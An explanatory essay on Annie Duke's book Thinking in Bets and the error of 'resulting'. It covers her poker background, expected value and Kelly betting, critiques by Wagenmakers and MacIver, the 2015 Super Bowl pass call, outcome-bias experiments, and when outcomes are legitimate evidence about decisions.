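# Annie Duke's Thinking in Bets and the idea of "resulting"

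## The book and its claim that every decision is a bet

*Thinking in Bets* (2018) is a book on decision making by Annie Duke, an American writer and consultant who played poker professionally for about twenty years. Duke argues that every decision is a bet on an uncertain future, and that people should not judge a decision by its result alone. Poker players call that mistake "resulting", and Duke's book introduced the term to readers outside poker.

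Duke came to poker from psychology. She studied at Columbia and then at the University of Pennsylvania, where she worked on how children learn their first language. Near the end of her graduate work she fell ill and postponed her interviews for academic jobs. As she told the neuroscientist Stuart Firestein in Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), her brother Howard Lederer, already a leading player, suggested that she earn some money at poker while she waited. She started in 1992, in small bars in Montana. In 2004 she won a World Series of Poker title against a field of 234 and then the $2 million Tournament of Champions, according to Wharton Executive Education. She retired from poker in 2012, turned to consulting and writing, and went back to finish her doctorate in 2023. Duke sees one interest running through both careers, because a child learning words and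 a player learning poker both get noisy feedback from an uncertain system and have to work out what to learn from it.

The book starts from the premise that two things determine how a person's life turns out: the quality of their decisions and luck. People confuse the two, so they draw the wrong lessons from experience. Duke recommends treating beliefs as bets and deciding how confident to be in each, then treating the explanation of each outcome as another bet, on whether skill or luck caused it. Because people tend to credit themselves for good results and blame chance for bad ones, she also recommends forming a small group of friends who agree to care about accuracy. Three people are enough, with two to disagree and one to referee. The last part of the book is about imagining the future before committing to it, for example by supposing that a plan has failed and asking why.

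### Chess, poker and a fair coin

Duke called her first chapter "Life Is Poker, Not Chess". She took the contrast from John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. According to Wink's summary of the passage, he regarded chess as a computation and poker as a game of deceit and competition, like life. Chess players can see the whole board and chance doesn't move the pieces, while a poker player cannot see the other hands or control the next card.

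An observer can infer more about the players' decisions from a chess result than from a poker result. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Making Good Decisions*, Duke imagines someone who knows only that Taylor beat Morgan. That person can conclude that Taylor made the better decisions if the game was chess, but can conclude very little if they played poker for an hour, because the worse hand can win. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, two aces are the best starting hand, yet they lose to two kings about 18% of the time when all the money goes in before the shared cards appear. Duke grants in FIRE's *Thinking about free speech in bets with Annie Duke* that even in chess, a loss shows only that a player did worse than the opponent, not that the player did badly in absolute terms.

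That conversation also included a good test case. The host, Nico Perrino, had just bought a flat with an old water heater. He had hired an inspector and taken out a warranty, but the heater burst before he moved in. He had not known that water expands in an unused heater and can rupture it. Duke asked whether he could reasonably have known this beforehand. She thought not, so the purchase was a good decision with a bad outcome, and he could use the fact about heaters next time. Decision quality in this sense is how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. Outcome quality is how well things turned out, which depends partly on luck.

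To compare choices whose results are uncertain, Duke uses expected value, the average payoff of a choice with each possible payoff weighted by its probability. Her standard example is a coin. Someone offers $2 for heads and asks for $1 on tails. On a fair coin the expected value is

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = +$0.50 a flip.

A player has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing ten flips in a row, and such a streak would not make the offer a bad bet. Over ten flips, the player gains $5 on average but needs at least four heads to come out ahead, and will fall short about 17% of the time. Over a hundred flips, the chance of ending behind drops below 1 in 2,000. Provided the player can keep betting, expected value is a very good guide to long-run results, though a poor one to the next flip.

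A bet with a positive expected value can still be a bad one if the stake is the wrong size. In Clearer Thinking's *Two things shape the course of your life* (2024), Duke says that she would not stake her last $1,000 on the same coin, because one flip could ruin her. To size her stake, she uses the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, but she misapplies it. She says that under this rule she should bet half her money, since her edge is 50 cents on the dollar. The Kelly formula divides the edge by the odds, which are two to one, so the right stake is a quarter. If she bets half her money each time, a win doubles it and a loss halves it, so she only breaks even over equal numbers of wins and losses. If she bets a quarter, a win multiplies her money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, a gain of 12.5% for each pair.

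### From money to beliefs

In *Thinking in Bets*, Annie Duke claims that every decision is a bet. The claim rests on a broad definition of a bet, which Derek Sivers records in his notes on the book as "a decision about an uncertain future". Anyone who chooses commits something of value (money, time, health, reputation) based on a belief about how things will go, and gives up the alternatives. Declining to act is also a bet. Duke describes most of these bets as being against the other future selves the chooser might have become, rather than against an opponent.

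Duke connects gambling to ordinary life through the story of John Hennigan, a professional gambler who bet $30,000 that he could live in Des Moines, Iowa, for a month and begged to get out of it after two days. In the extract published as *Embracing Uncertainty*, she argues that Hennigan's decision was like anyone's decision about a job in another city, except that the gamblers openly called it a bet. Someone considering such a job weighs the pay against leaving friends and colleagues, and the job may end or disappoint. Employers face the same problem, since they have to make an offer attractive enough to accept without paying more than the new employee brings in.

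Duke wants people to say openly that their decisions are bets because she doubts they can think harder just by resolving to. She says the economist Colin Camerer told her that the part of the brain behind slow, deliberate thought is "already overtaxed". She also holds that people form most beliefs by hearing something and believing it, and only sometimes check it afterwards. Asking "Wanna bet?" is an easy way to prompt that check. On *The Insight*, a podcast from the investment firm Oaktree, she lists the questions a person considers on hearing it: how probable is this really, and what does the other side know that I don't?

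The terms of a bet can also put a number on a vague belief. Suppose a woman says she is sure that a film won an Oscar, and a friend asks her to risk $3 to win $1. If *p* is the probability that she is right, the bet is worth *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $3 to her. This is zero at *p* = 0.75, so if she accepts and cares only about the money, she must be at least 75% confident. In general, the threshold is the stake divided by the stake plus the possible winnings. For Duke's coin it is one third, well below a fair coin's one-half chance.

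A refusal is harder to interpret. It may mean that her confidence is below 75%, but she may also dislike losing money or suspect that the friend has just looked up the answer. People may also avoid a bet because taking one side could seem hurtful. In Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Duke on Poker, Probabilities, and How We Make Decisions* (2020), Duke says she would never bet with some friends on whether their child will get into a particular university, because taking the other side could sound like a prediction of failure. Her own family is more willing to bet on personal matters. When she went on a first date with the man she later married, her brother and brother-in-law made a market on whether the two would marry, and bid 22 and 23.

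Another reason Duke favors stating beliefs as percentages is that it makes them easier to revise. Moving from 58% to 46% is less painful than admitting to having been wrong. An explicit estimate also gives other people something to correct and leaves a record for later.

These arguments do not show whether stakes or stated probabilities make people more accurate. Duke suggests in the book that scientists might be more accurate if they had to bet on whether results would replicate, which an experiment could test. Her own experience at the table is mixed evidence. Poker players have money on their beliefs all day and tend to lose it when they fool themselves. Yet Duke told the economist Tyler Cowen in their conversation how easy it was to put her losses down to bad luck and her wins down to skill, although she had studied exactly this bias as a psychologist. So a stake does not remove the bias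 by itself. A bet also combines money, the need to name a number, and an opponent who may know more. Any of these could improve accuracy, and her experience does not separate their effects.

### Older versions of the idea

Neither half of Duke's thesis was new. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in "Truth and Probability" that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". In his example, we go to the station betting that a train will run, and we would stay at home if we did not believe this strongly enough. Ramsey wanted a theory of partial belief, and he thought that a person's readiness to bet reveals how strongly they believe something, which is also the idea behind "Wanna bet?" Suppes notes in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that Ramsey wrote the essay in 1926 and that it was published in 1931, after his death. The statistician Dennis Lindley made the point more plainly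 in *Making Decisions* (1985). People who plan a picnic without knowing whether it will rain do not say that they are gambling, but Lindley could find no better word for it.

The psychologist Ward Edwards came closest to Duke's full position. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with a 1984 passage in which Edwards calls a decision a bet and says that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards described this as a very familiar elementary point. The paper pairs the passage with a 1662 complaint by the French theologian Antoine Arnauld that people blame those who acted wisely for harm that came about by chance. Duke added the poker player's vocabulary and a set of habits, for readers who don't read textbooks on decision analysis.

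Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a professor of psychological methods at the University of Amsterdam, minded that she did not mention these predecessors. His two-part review is the most careful reading of the book by a statistician in this tradition. In *Book Review of "Thinking in Bets", Part 1 of 2*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, he gives the book four stars out of five, agrees with its advice in general and finds some of its exercises original. He withholds the fifth star because of what he calls traps.

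The first is the missing literature. Duke's main ideas are Bayesian, in that they treat probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. But she does not cite Lindley, and as far as Wagenmakers could tell the word "Bayesian" never appears. He accepts that a bestseller cannot carry a full bibliography. Still, Duke encourages readers to revise their beliefs, and without Bayes' rule they have no way to check whether they have revised them by the right amount. Her own shift from 58% to 46%, for example, changes the odds from about 1.38 to 1 to 0.85 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, that is right only if the new evidence was about 1.6 times as likely to turn up if the belief was false as if it was true.

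His corrections on statistics are harder to dismiss. Duke presents scientific publishing as a model of honesty about uncertainty. She likens a p-value to a statement of confidence on a scale from zero to ten, and a confidence interval to a range of plausible alternatives. Wagenmakers answers that both comparisons are wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the researcher can be 97% confident in the finding. Saying how probable a hypothesis is, or which values are plausible, as Duke has in mind, requires a Bayesian analysis. Wagenmakers adds that nearly everyone gets this wrong. He is disappointed that Duke chose p-values, because they are used in practice to sort results into significant and not significant, which encourages the black-and-white thinking her book argues against.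 The mistake doesn't affect her advice about decisions, but it removes one of her examples of an institution that already follows it.

He also objects to her praise for Heterodox Academy, an organisation that wants more conservatives in social science. He thinks listening to opponents helps only when they know the subject and argue in good faith.

*Book Review of "Thinking in Bets", Part 2 of 2* describes Duke's picture of time as a tree. The trunk is the past and the branches are possible futures, with thicker branches for more probable ones. The present works like a chainsaw that cuts off every branch except the one that happened, so afterward it seems to have been the only one. Duke uses this image to explain hindsight bias, the belief, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was.

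Wagenmakers thinks the picture of the future as a tree is mostly wrong. Duke opens her book with a pass in the 2015 Super Bowl that an opponent intercepted, and he imagines rebuilding the stadium atom by atom and running the play again. He argues that the same defender would catch the ball every time, since he doubts that quantum chance is large enough to matter to a football. In his view, only one future was ever possible, and the uncertainty lay in what people knew. He sees hindsight bias as a failure to remember how ignorant we were a few seconds earlier, and he prefers to compare the future to a film that nobody has seen before.

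This doesn't affect Duke's arithmetic, because the coin is worth 50 cents a flip whether "one half" describes branching worlds or the player's ignorance. Her notion of luck is more vulnerable. In the Clearer Thinking interview she separates luck, an outside force we can't control, from information we merely lack. If Wagenmakers is right, the line between them depends on what a person can find out, and the burst water heater counts as luck for Perrino and ignorance for a plumber. Duke's test of what someone could reasonably have known fits that difference better than her tree does.

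### How far life resembles poker

David MacIver makes a broader objection in *Life is neither poker nor tennis*. He also praises the book, as the most accessible practical manual of rationality he knows, and would recommend it to most people. But he says it is "wrong about everything". He argues that Duke learned a set of skills in a place where they nearly always work, so she never had to learn when they don't. Poker pits players against one another and is highly structured. Its probabilities are well defined and easy to calculate, and it has a single measure of success, money (or, he adds with the Kelly criterion in mind, the logarithm of money). Life outside poker has these features only partly or not at all. MacIver also defends hindsight bias itself, which is a separate argument.

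Duke had conceded much of the point about probabilities before the book came out. After describing the coin to Nautilus, she added that in most real decisions "we haven't examined the coin", so we do not know whether it is fair, or even whether it has both a head and a tail. The decider's job is then to reduce the uncertainty as far as possible and accept what remains. MacIver also makes poker seem more calculable than it is. Players can easily work out the chance that the next card is a spade, but they have to use thin evidence to estimate whether a stranger is bluffing, much as an employer does to estimate whether a candidate will stay.

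Duke also addresses how success is measured. She says people make good decisions relative to their own goals, and the payoffs need not be money. A Philadelphia Eagles fan like her, for example, might sensibly bet against the team in a Super Bowl so that the winnings would be some consolation if it lost. The example shows that two kinds of value can be measured on one scale if a person can say how much of one would make up for the other. Duke was not sure she could say how much money would make up for an Eagles loss. Such a judgment is harder still for a choice between a career and a marriage, and MacIver claimed only that such measures are more complex and less well defined than a stack of chips.

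Most of what Duke teaches still applies when a decision involves no opponent. "Wanna bet?" is less effective in that case, because part of its effect comes from facing someone who may know something the bettor doesn't. Someone deciding alone whether to move house has to find that challenge elsewhere, and Duke's group of truth-seeking friends is best understood as a way to provide it.

The remaining objection is about structure, and Duke's example of the unexamined coin does not answer it. A person who wonders whether a coin is fair already knows that there is a coin, that it will land one way or the other, and what each result pays. MacIver complains that in life people often know none of this, and that games cannot teach the skill of working out which game one is in, because they remove the need for it. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, raised nearly the same difficulty with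 Duke, saying that people sometimes have the wrong model of the situation rather than a missing number. She treated this as another kind of missing knowledge. When he asked whether calculation might then be self-defeating, she replied that people should attempt it for any decision that matters, because "you're doing it anyway". Someone who orders from a menu has forecast which dish they will like most, and it is better to make that forecast where others can inspect it.

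Duke's reply proves less than she wants. She counts every choice as an expected-value calculation, treating a gut reaction as a bad calculation and a rule such as always helping one's friends as a shortcut to one. By that definition nobody could decide any other way, so the fact that people are "doing it anyway" is no evidence that using explicit numbers works better. It may well work better when the options are clear and the guesses are roughly right. But when someone has left out the most important possibility, careful figures for the rest can make a bad plan look sound.

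Cowen asked Duke whether good poker players make better decisions in the rest of their lives. She said that a handful do, the ones who care about process. But she could easily recall others who would beat everyone at the poker table and a minute later be losing the money at craps or baccarat, where every bet has a negative expected value for the player.

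## Resulting, or judging a decision by how it turned out

When Annie Duke took up poker, more experienced players warned her against "resulting", meaning changing a strategy because a few hands had gone badly. In *Thinking in Bets*, Duke calls this the "tendency to equate the quality of a decision with the quality of its outcome". In her interview with Nautilus she put it less strongly, as "creating too tight a relationship" between the two. The weaker version is more accurate, because outcomes do carry some information. Duke is willing to judge someone's driving from 15 accidents in a year, but not from one. Resulting is therefore treating an outcome as a reliable signal of how good the decision was.

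Psychologists study two narrower mistakes that often go with resulting. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. A colleague shows hindsight bias if he now feels that the death was likely all along and that the risk must have looked more like 20%. Another colleague shows outcome bias if she accepts the 8% and knows everything the doctor knew, but still rates the recommendation lower than if the patient had lived. Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome can affect how people judge a decision either directly or by changing how likely they think the outcome was, and they note that both can happen at once. Resulting covers both, as well as the most common case in daily life, in which the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew and goes by the outcome alone.

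Duke calls hindsight bias the "companion" of resulting, and she found both in a chief executive she advised. He named firing his company's president as his worst decision of the year, because sales were falling and two replacements had failed. When Duke asked how he had decided, he said the company had compared itself with competitors, identified the president's weak points, hired a coach for him, and considered splitting his job. Everyone in the room agreed that the decision had been reasonable, but the executive believed he should have known it would go badly. The group heard only his account, so its verdict is not strong evidence. Duke says she has run this exercise with many executives, and all of them named the decisions with the best and worst results as their best and worst decisions.

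### Four combinations

A decision can be good or bad, and so can its outcome. The statistician Mark Otto gives each of the four combinations a name in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). In poker, a "bad beat" is a loss with a hand that was a strong favorite.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

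Someone who judges by results is right about deserved wins and just deserts but wrong about the other two. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people are rewarded for the decision before anyone notices what was wrong with it. Duke's example is driving home drunk and arriving safely. If each trip carried a 1% chance of a crash (an invented figure), about 60% of people who made 50 trips would never crash, and each would have 50 safe trips as apparent evidence that they drive well when drunk.

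A bad beat can also mislead people into giving up a sound strategy, but losing at least makes them examine what happened. In *Innovating in Bets* (Duke, Andreessen and Chokshi, 2019), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Duke imagines property investors whose model predicts what a building is worth. If the appraisal comes in 10% low, everyone meets to find out what went wrong with the model, but nobody calls a meeting if it comes in 10% high, although the model has missed by just as much.

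To use the table, someone has to grade the decision without looking at the outcome, which may be the hard part. Otto describes a US programme that used a statistical model to set duck-hunting rules. In a dry year with few ducks, the model unexpectedly recommended a generous season. The technical team adopted the recommendation to keep regulators and hunters committed to the programme, but none of the regulators then used the full season allowed. Otto asks whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck, but doesn't answer.

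### Pete Carroll's pass

Duke's main case raises the same difficulty. With 26 seconds left in the 2015 Super Bowl, the Seattle Seahawks trailed the New England Patriots by four points. They had one timeout and the ball one yard from the goal line. It was second down, so they had up to three more attempts, and they needed a touchdown because a field goal is worth only three points. Nearly everyone expected the coach, Pete Carroll, to give the ball to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best running backs in the league. Instead, the quarterback, Russell Wilson, threw a quick slant, a short pass angled towards the middle of the field. The Patriots' Malcolm Butler jumped in front of the receiver and intercepted the pass. WGBH's *After the Game Looking Back at the Worst Call in Super Bowl* (2015) collects the reaction, including an ESPN columnist's view that Carroll only had to "apply a little common sense".

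Duke thinks the critics believed this only because the play didn't work. If Wilson had completed the pass, she says, the headlines would have called the decision brilliant. She argues that the call was sound because interceptions from that spot are rare. She reports that teams threw 66 passes from an opponent's one-yard line that season and none were intercepted, and that about 2% were intercepted over the previous fifteen seasons.

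Independent counts differ from Duke's, but not by enough to weaken her argument. The Thomas Jefferson Institute counts 109 passes from the one-yard line that season and one interception, presumably Butler's. Duke's 66 may be the number of touchdowns rather than attempts, which would give a believable scoring rate of about 60%. Even if 66 is the number of attempts, the absence of interceptions is weak evidence, since a true interception rate of 4% would produce none in 66 passes about 7% of the time. Data from several seasons are more useful. Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* found that over five years, passes from the one-yard line scored 50.1% of the time and lost the ball 1.9% of the time, against 54.1% and 1.5% for runs. Goldner (2015), in *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception*, used fifteen seasons of plays to estimate the higher risk in his title. He concluded that Seattle's play-calling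 "wasn't ideal, but it wasn't that bad either".

On those figures a single run is slightly better than a single pass. The argument for passing depends on the clock, which keeps moving after a failed run but stops after an incomplete pass. As The Conversation's *Worst Coaching Call Ever* explains, with one timeout Seattle could fit in at most two runs, so a pass was a free third play. The following numbers are illustrative but close to Grantland's. Let a run score 55% of the time and a pass 50%, with defenders intercepting 2% of passes. Then

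two runs: 1 − 0.45² ≈ 80%

a pass, then two runs if it falls incomplete: 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.80 ≈ 88%.

If interceptions replace some of the incomplete passes, passing remains the better choice until about 13% of passes are intercepted, at least four times any of the estimates above. It also remains the better choice unless a run scores more than about 80% of the time. Lynch's record doesn't show clearly whether he was that likely to score. A writer at Econlib (2015) notes that he gained at least a yard on 22 of his 24 runs that day, which would put him well above the threshold. But most runs do not start against a defence packed along its own goal line, and the Thomas Jefferson Institute counted four failures in his five attempts from the one-yard line that season.

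This comparison omits an option. Seattle could have run first, called the timeout if the run failed, then passed, then run again. That also gives three plays, and with the same numbers it succeeds about 89% of the time, slightly more than passing first, because the team risks an interception only if the first run fails. The clock is therefore a reason to pass once, but not specifically on second down. Carroll gave another reason for that, reported in *What went wrong on the Seahawks' final play* on the NFL's website. New England had sent on its goal-line defenders, a bad matchup for a run, so he would throw "to kind of waste that play" and run on third and fourth down. Keeping the timeout also meant that New England would still have had to prepare for both a run and a pass on third down.

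Another of Carroll's motives looks weaker. According to *Pete Carroll concedes worst result of a call ever*, also from the NFL's website, he wanted to avoid leaving New England's quarterback, Tom Brady, enough time to answer a touchdown. *Game Theory Cannot Rationalize Seattle's Super Bowl Loss*, from the investment blog Pragmatic Capitalism, puts New England's chance of scoring in the seconds left after a second-down touchdown at 0.7%, which is too small to plan around.

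A better criticism is that passing was reasonable but this particular pass was not. The Federalist's *3 Reasons Why Pete Carroll's Play Call Wasn't Totally Insane* (2015) defends passing, then asks why a coach worried about defenders crowding the middle would throw there. A reader replying to Princeton CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling* suggests a fade or a corner route, which send the receiver towards the edge of the field, where an interception is less likely. The historical interception rates that Duke cites average all these kinds of pass together, so they may understate the risk of a slant into a crowd.

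In the illustrative numbers, Seattle still had about an 80% chance of winning after an incomplete pass, because it could run twice more, and almost no chance after an interception. Compared with an incomplete pass, a touchdown therefore raises the chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, and an interception lowers it by about 80. A riskier route has to score about four percentage points more often to make up for each extra percentage point of interceptions. If Carroll thought he could waste second down, he had good reason to choose the pass least likely to be intercepted.

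So Duke has good grounds for calling the decision to pass defensible, but not for telling Nautilus that it was "pretty brilliant". Her complaint about the critics still holds. If defenders intercepted 6% of such slants, three times the assumed rate, Seattle's chance of winning would fall only from 88% to 85%, which is too small a difference to make the call the worst in Super Bowl history. Some people disliked the call before they saw the result, including the Econlib writer, who wanted Lynch to run. But their objection would have attracted little attention if the pass had scored a touchdown.

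In the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, Duke imagines that Lynch had run twice and failed twice, and Seattle had lost. She expects that commentators would have praised New England's defence instead of attacking Carroll. If she is right, people blame a decision most for a bad outcome when the decision was unusual. Duke compares this to a couple who miss a flight because of traffic. They comfort each other if they took their normal route, but not if one of them had proposed a shortcut. She thinks this gives coaches a reason to choose plays that won't get them shouted at, and so helps explain why American football has been slow to adopt strategies supported by statistical analysis.

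### What the experiments measured

Psychologists can study resulting by describing the same decision with two different endings, a comparison that a real game like the Super Bowl doesn't allow. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a seven-point scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Some cases differed only in whether the treatment worked, and the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it did. They rated the success higher in 44% of these pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and both equally in the rest.

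That sample was tiny, and every student saw both endings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their analysis in advance and repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect was large. The gap between the average ratings for the two endings was 1.10 times the typical spread of the ratings (d = 1.10) when the physician made the decision, and 0.77 times when the patient did.

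Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put a version of the same case to 2,058 Americans as part of a much longer survey. They also changed the risk. People who read that the operation succeeded were told that it kills 8% of patients, and people who read that the man died were told 2%. The decision that ended in death therefore had the better odds, but respondents rated the successful one higher, so the gap between the two groups probably understates the effect of the outcome. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, the average ratings were 1.64 for the success and 1.04 for the death. The researchers also asked a language model to answer as each respondent would, and it rated the decision favorably whichever way it ended.

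All three studies included a version in which the physician decides, so their averages can be set side by side.

| Study | People rating this version | Stated risk of death | Average after success | Average after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 | 8% in both | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | 8% in both | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 8% with success, 2% with failure | 1.66 | 0.88 |

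In all three studies, people rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded than when the patient died, and the two large samples leave little doubt that the effect is real. But the averages do not support Duke's stronger definition of resulting, which is equating the quality of a decision with the quality of its outcome. People who did that would have called the fatal operation a bad decision, whereas participants in the two large studies rated it, on average, as more right than wrong. None of the three studies included a group that wasn't told the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

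It is also unclear whether the people in these studies were making a mistake by their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the outcome still influenced the seven. Aiyer and colleagues asked all their participants, and most thought the outcome *should* count. The 44 who said it should not also gave higher ratings after a success (d = 0.64), but with so few people the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants in that study, then, were applying a standard that Duke rejects rather than failing to meet one they accept.

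In medical cases, readers may suspect that the physician knew more than the description included. Baron and Hershey's later experiments used gambles to reduce this suspicion. In one, the students read about someone choosing between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. They rated the choice to gamble higher when the gamble won. They even rated the person who took the sure money higher if the gamble would have lost.

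In another experiment, 111 students in a class on decision making imagined a fellow student choosing a deck of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. That switch is a mistake after a red card, which suggests that the unknown deck has more reds, but correct after a black card. Yet participants trusted the student more after the mistaken switch. When the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let that person choose again and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

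These participants had nothing at stake. But Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, paid 75 people partly by performance to recognise pictures over 40 rounds with advice from an automated aid. When the aid was wrong, their trust in it fell further if their own final answer was also wrong, although the aid had made the same error either way. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), as summarised by Aiyer and colleagues, studied professional basketball coaches, whose jobs depend on their decisions. The coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. This is close to what the older players warned Duke about.

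### Duke's remedies

Duke's most direct remedy is to leave out the result when asking for advice. A strong player asking about a hand describes the cards, the bets and the opponents only up to the point of decision. Duke may not even reveal what she chose, because that could also influence the answer. She learned this from a group of leading players who discussed difficult hands in great detail. Otto recounts that the first time Duke began a story about an unlucky loss, Erik Seidel, one of the group, cut her off because there was nothing to learn from a loss that was only bad luck.

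Her second remedy is a group of truth-seeking friends. She wants its members to examine wins as closely as losses, and to ask after a loss whether they should have lost more, as well as whether they could have lost less. In her example, she has the best cards and bets as much as she thinks her opponent will pay. The opponent calls so quickly that she realises she could have bet more, and then wins with a lucky last card. She underestimated how much the opponent would pay, so she should have bet more and lost a bigger pot. She would miss that lesson if she only regretted the loss.

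On the podcast, she also tells companies to write down a forecast beforehand, along with how long it needs to play out and what would make them revisit it early. They can then judge the result by how close it came to the forecast rather than by whether it was welcome. Otto suggests a decision journal for personal choices and a shared log for projects. Such records also limit hindsight bias because they preserve what people believed before they knew the outcome.

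Leaving out the result when asking for advice prevents outcome bias in the listener, who can't be swayed by something they don't know. This doesn't show that players who ask for advice this way go on to make better decisions. For cases in which the outcome is already known, Sezer and colleagues (2016) tested a related method. According to Aiyer and colleagues, they reduced the bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for a rating. Baron and Hershey's first experiment gives a slight reason to think written records may help. Many of their students said that they remembered their rating of the earlier version of a case and repeated it whatever the new outcome, which helps to explain why nearly half the pairs received equal ratings. Neither study tested accuracy groups or decision journals as Duke describes them.

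Deciding to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough. Four of Baron and Hershey's students said they had not taken it into account, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

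## When an outcome is evidence about the decision

The case against resulting can be written as a short argument:

1. The quality of a decision depends only on what the decision maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time.
2. Nobody could have known the outcome at the time.
3. So the outcome is irrelevant to the quality of the decision.

The conclusion follows if "irrelevant" means that the outcome doesn't make the decision better or worse. A crash tomorrow cannot change how carefully a pilot checked the plane today. But this doesn't mean that someone judging the pilot should ignore the crash. That person probably didn't see the check, and crashes are more likely after careless checks.

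Baron and Hershey make this point in the same paper as their experiments, by sorting information according to who has it. Actor information is known only to the decision maker, judge information only to the person judging the decision, and joint information to both. Judge information usually includes the outcome. In the bypass case, the 8% risk of death was joint information, and the instructions were meant to rule out actor information. Real decisions nearly always involve some. For example, anyone could look up the interception rates that bore on Pete Carroll's pass, but only he and his staff knew how the receivers had looked in practice that week.

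Baron and Hershey accept two indirect uses of outcomes. An outcome can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, because disasters that happen are more likely to have looked probable beforehand than disasters that don't. They think it reasonable to begin by suspecting bad decisions after a space-shuttle accident if one knows nothing else about it. Outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to hide what they knew. An outcome can also help estimate the probabilities for the next similar choice, as the first card from the unknown deck did in their experiment.

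Courts must decide when juries may use outcomes as evidence. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) discusses a case in which a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if reaching for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not hear that, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. They had the better argument, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as though he were drawing a gun. Wittlin, a legal scholar, concludes that courts should admit such evidence more often than they do.

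### How much a failure shows

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that a manager is careful, and that careful choices succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 50%. Then one of the manager's choices fails. The chance of a careful manager and a failure was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance of a careless manager and a failure was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. So

P(careful, given a failure) = 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.15) ≈ 48%.

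Each further failure multiplies the odds that the manager is careful by 0.4, the ratio of the two failure rates. After five failures in a row, the judge should be only about 2% sure that the manager is careful. This assumes the failures had separate causes. If one recession caused all five, they are only slightly more informative than a single failure.

Now suppose that careful choices succeed 52% of the time and careless ones still succeed 50% of the time. One failure lowers the judge's confidence only from 70% to about 69%, and it would take about 22 in a row to lower it to 48%. Even over 2,500 choices, chance alone typically moves the success rate by about one percentage point, so a two-point gap is still hard to detect.

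Duke accepts that outcomes can be evidence about decisions, since she would judge a driver by 15 accidents in a year. She told Nautilus that she objects to using an outcome as a "perfect signal" when the sample is small. Suppose one driver in ten is reckless, and each accident is twice as likely with a reckless driver as with a careful one. One accident then raises the probability that a driver is reckless from 10% to 18%, and fifteen raise it above 99.9%. People can't build up a record like that for choices they make only once, such as some about advanced AI.

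Even a single outcome can be strong evidence. If each accident were ten times as likely with a reckless driver, one accident would make recklessness more likely than not. In Wittlin's medical example, a fatal heart attack after surgery is worse for the patient than discomfort from a sponge left in the abdomen, but the sponge is much stronger evidence of malpractice because careful surgical teams almost never leave one behind. The size of a loss can also matter. If a client asks for a safe investment and loses 2%, the adviser may well have been competent, but a loss of 99% suggests negligence or even fraud.

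Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised psychological studies of judging decisions by their outcomes for failing to establish that the habit was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring A from B because A implies B. He added that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. Someone would commit the fallacy by reasoning that this choice was careless because it failed and careless choices often fail. The calculation above avoids it by also counting how often careful choices fail and how common careful managers are.

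### When the judge has seen everything

A judge who has watched the whole decision process and knows that the manager was careful starts with a 100% probability of care rather than 70%, and no failure can lower it. Wittlin's example is a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at a casino roulette table. Everyone knows that he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so the result is no evidence about whether the bet was prudent, and a court should ignore it.

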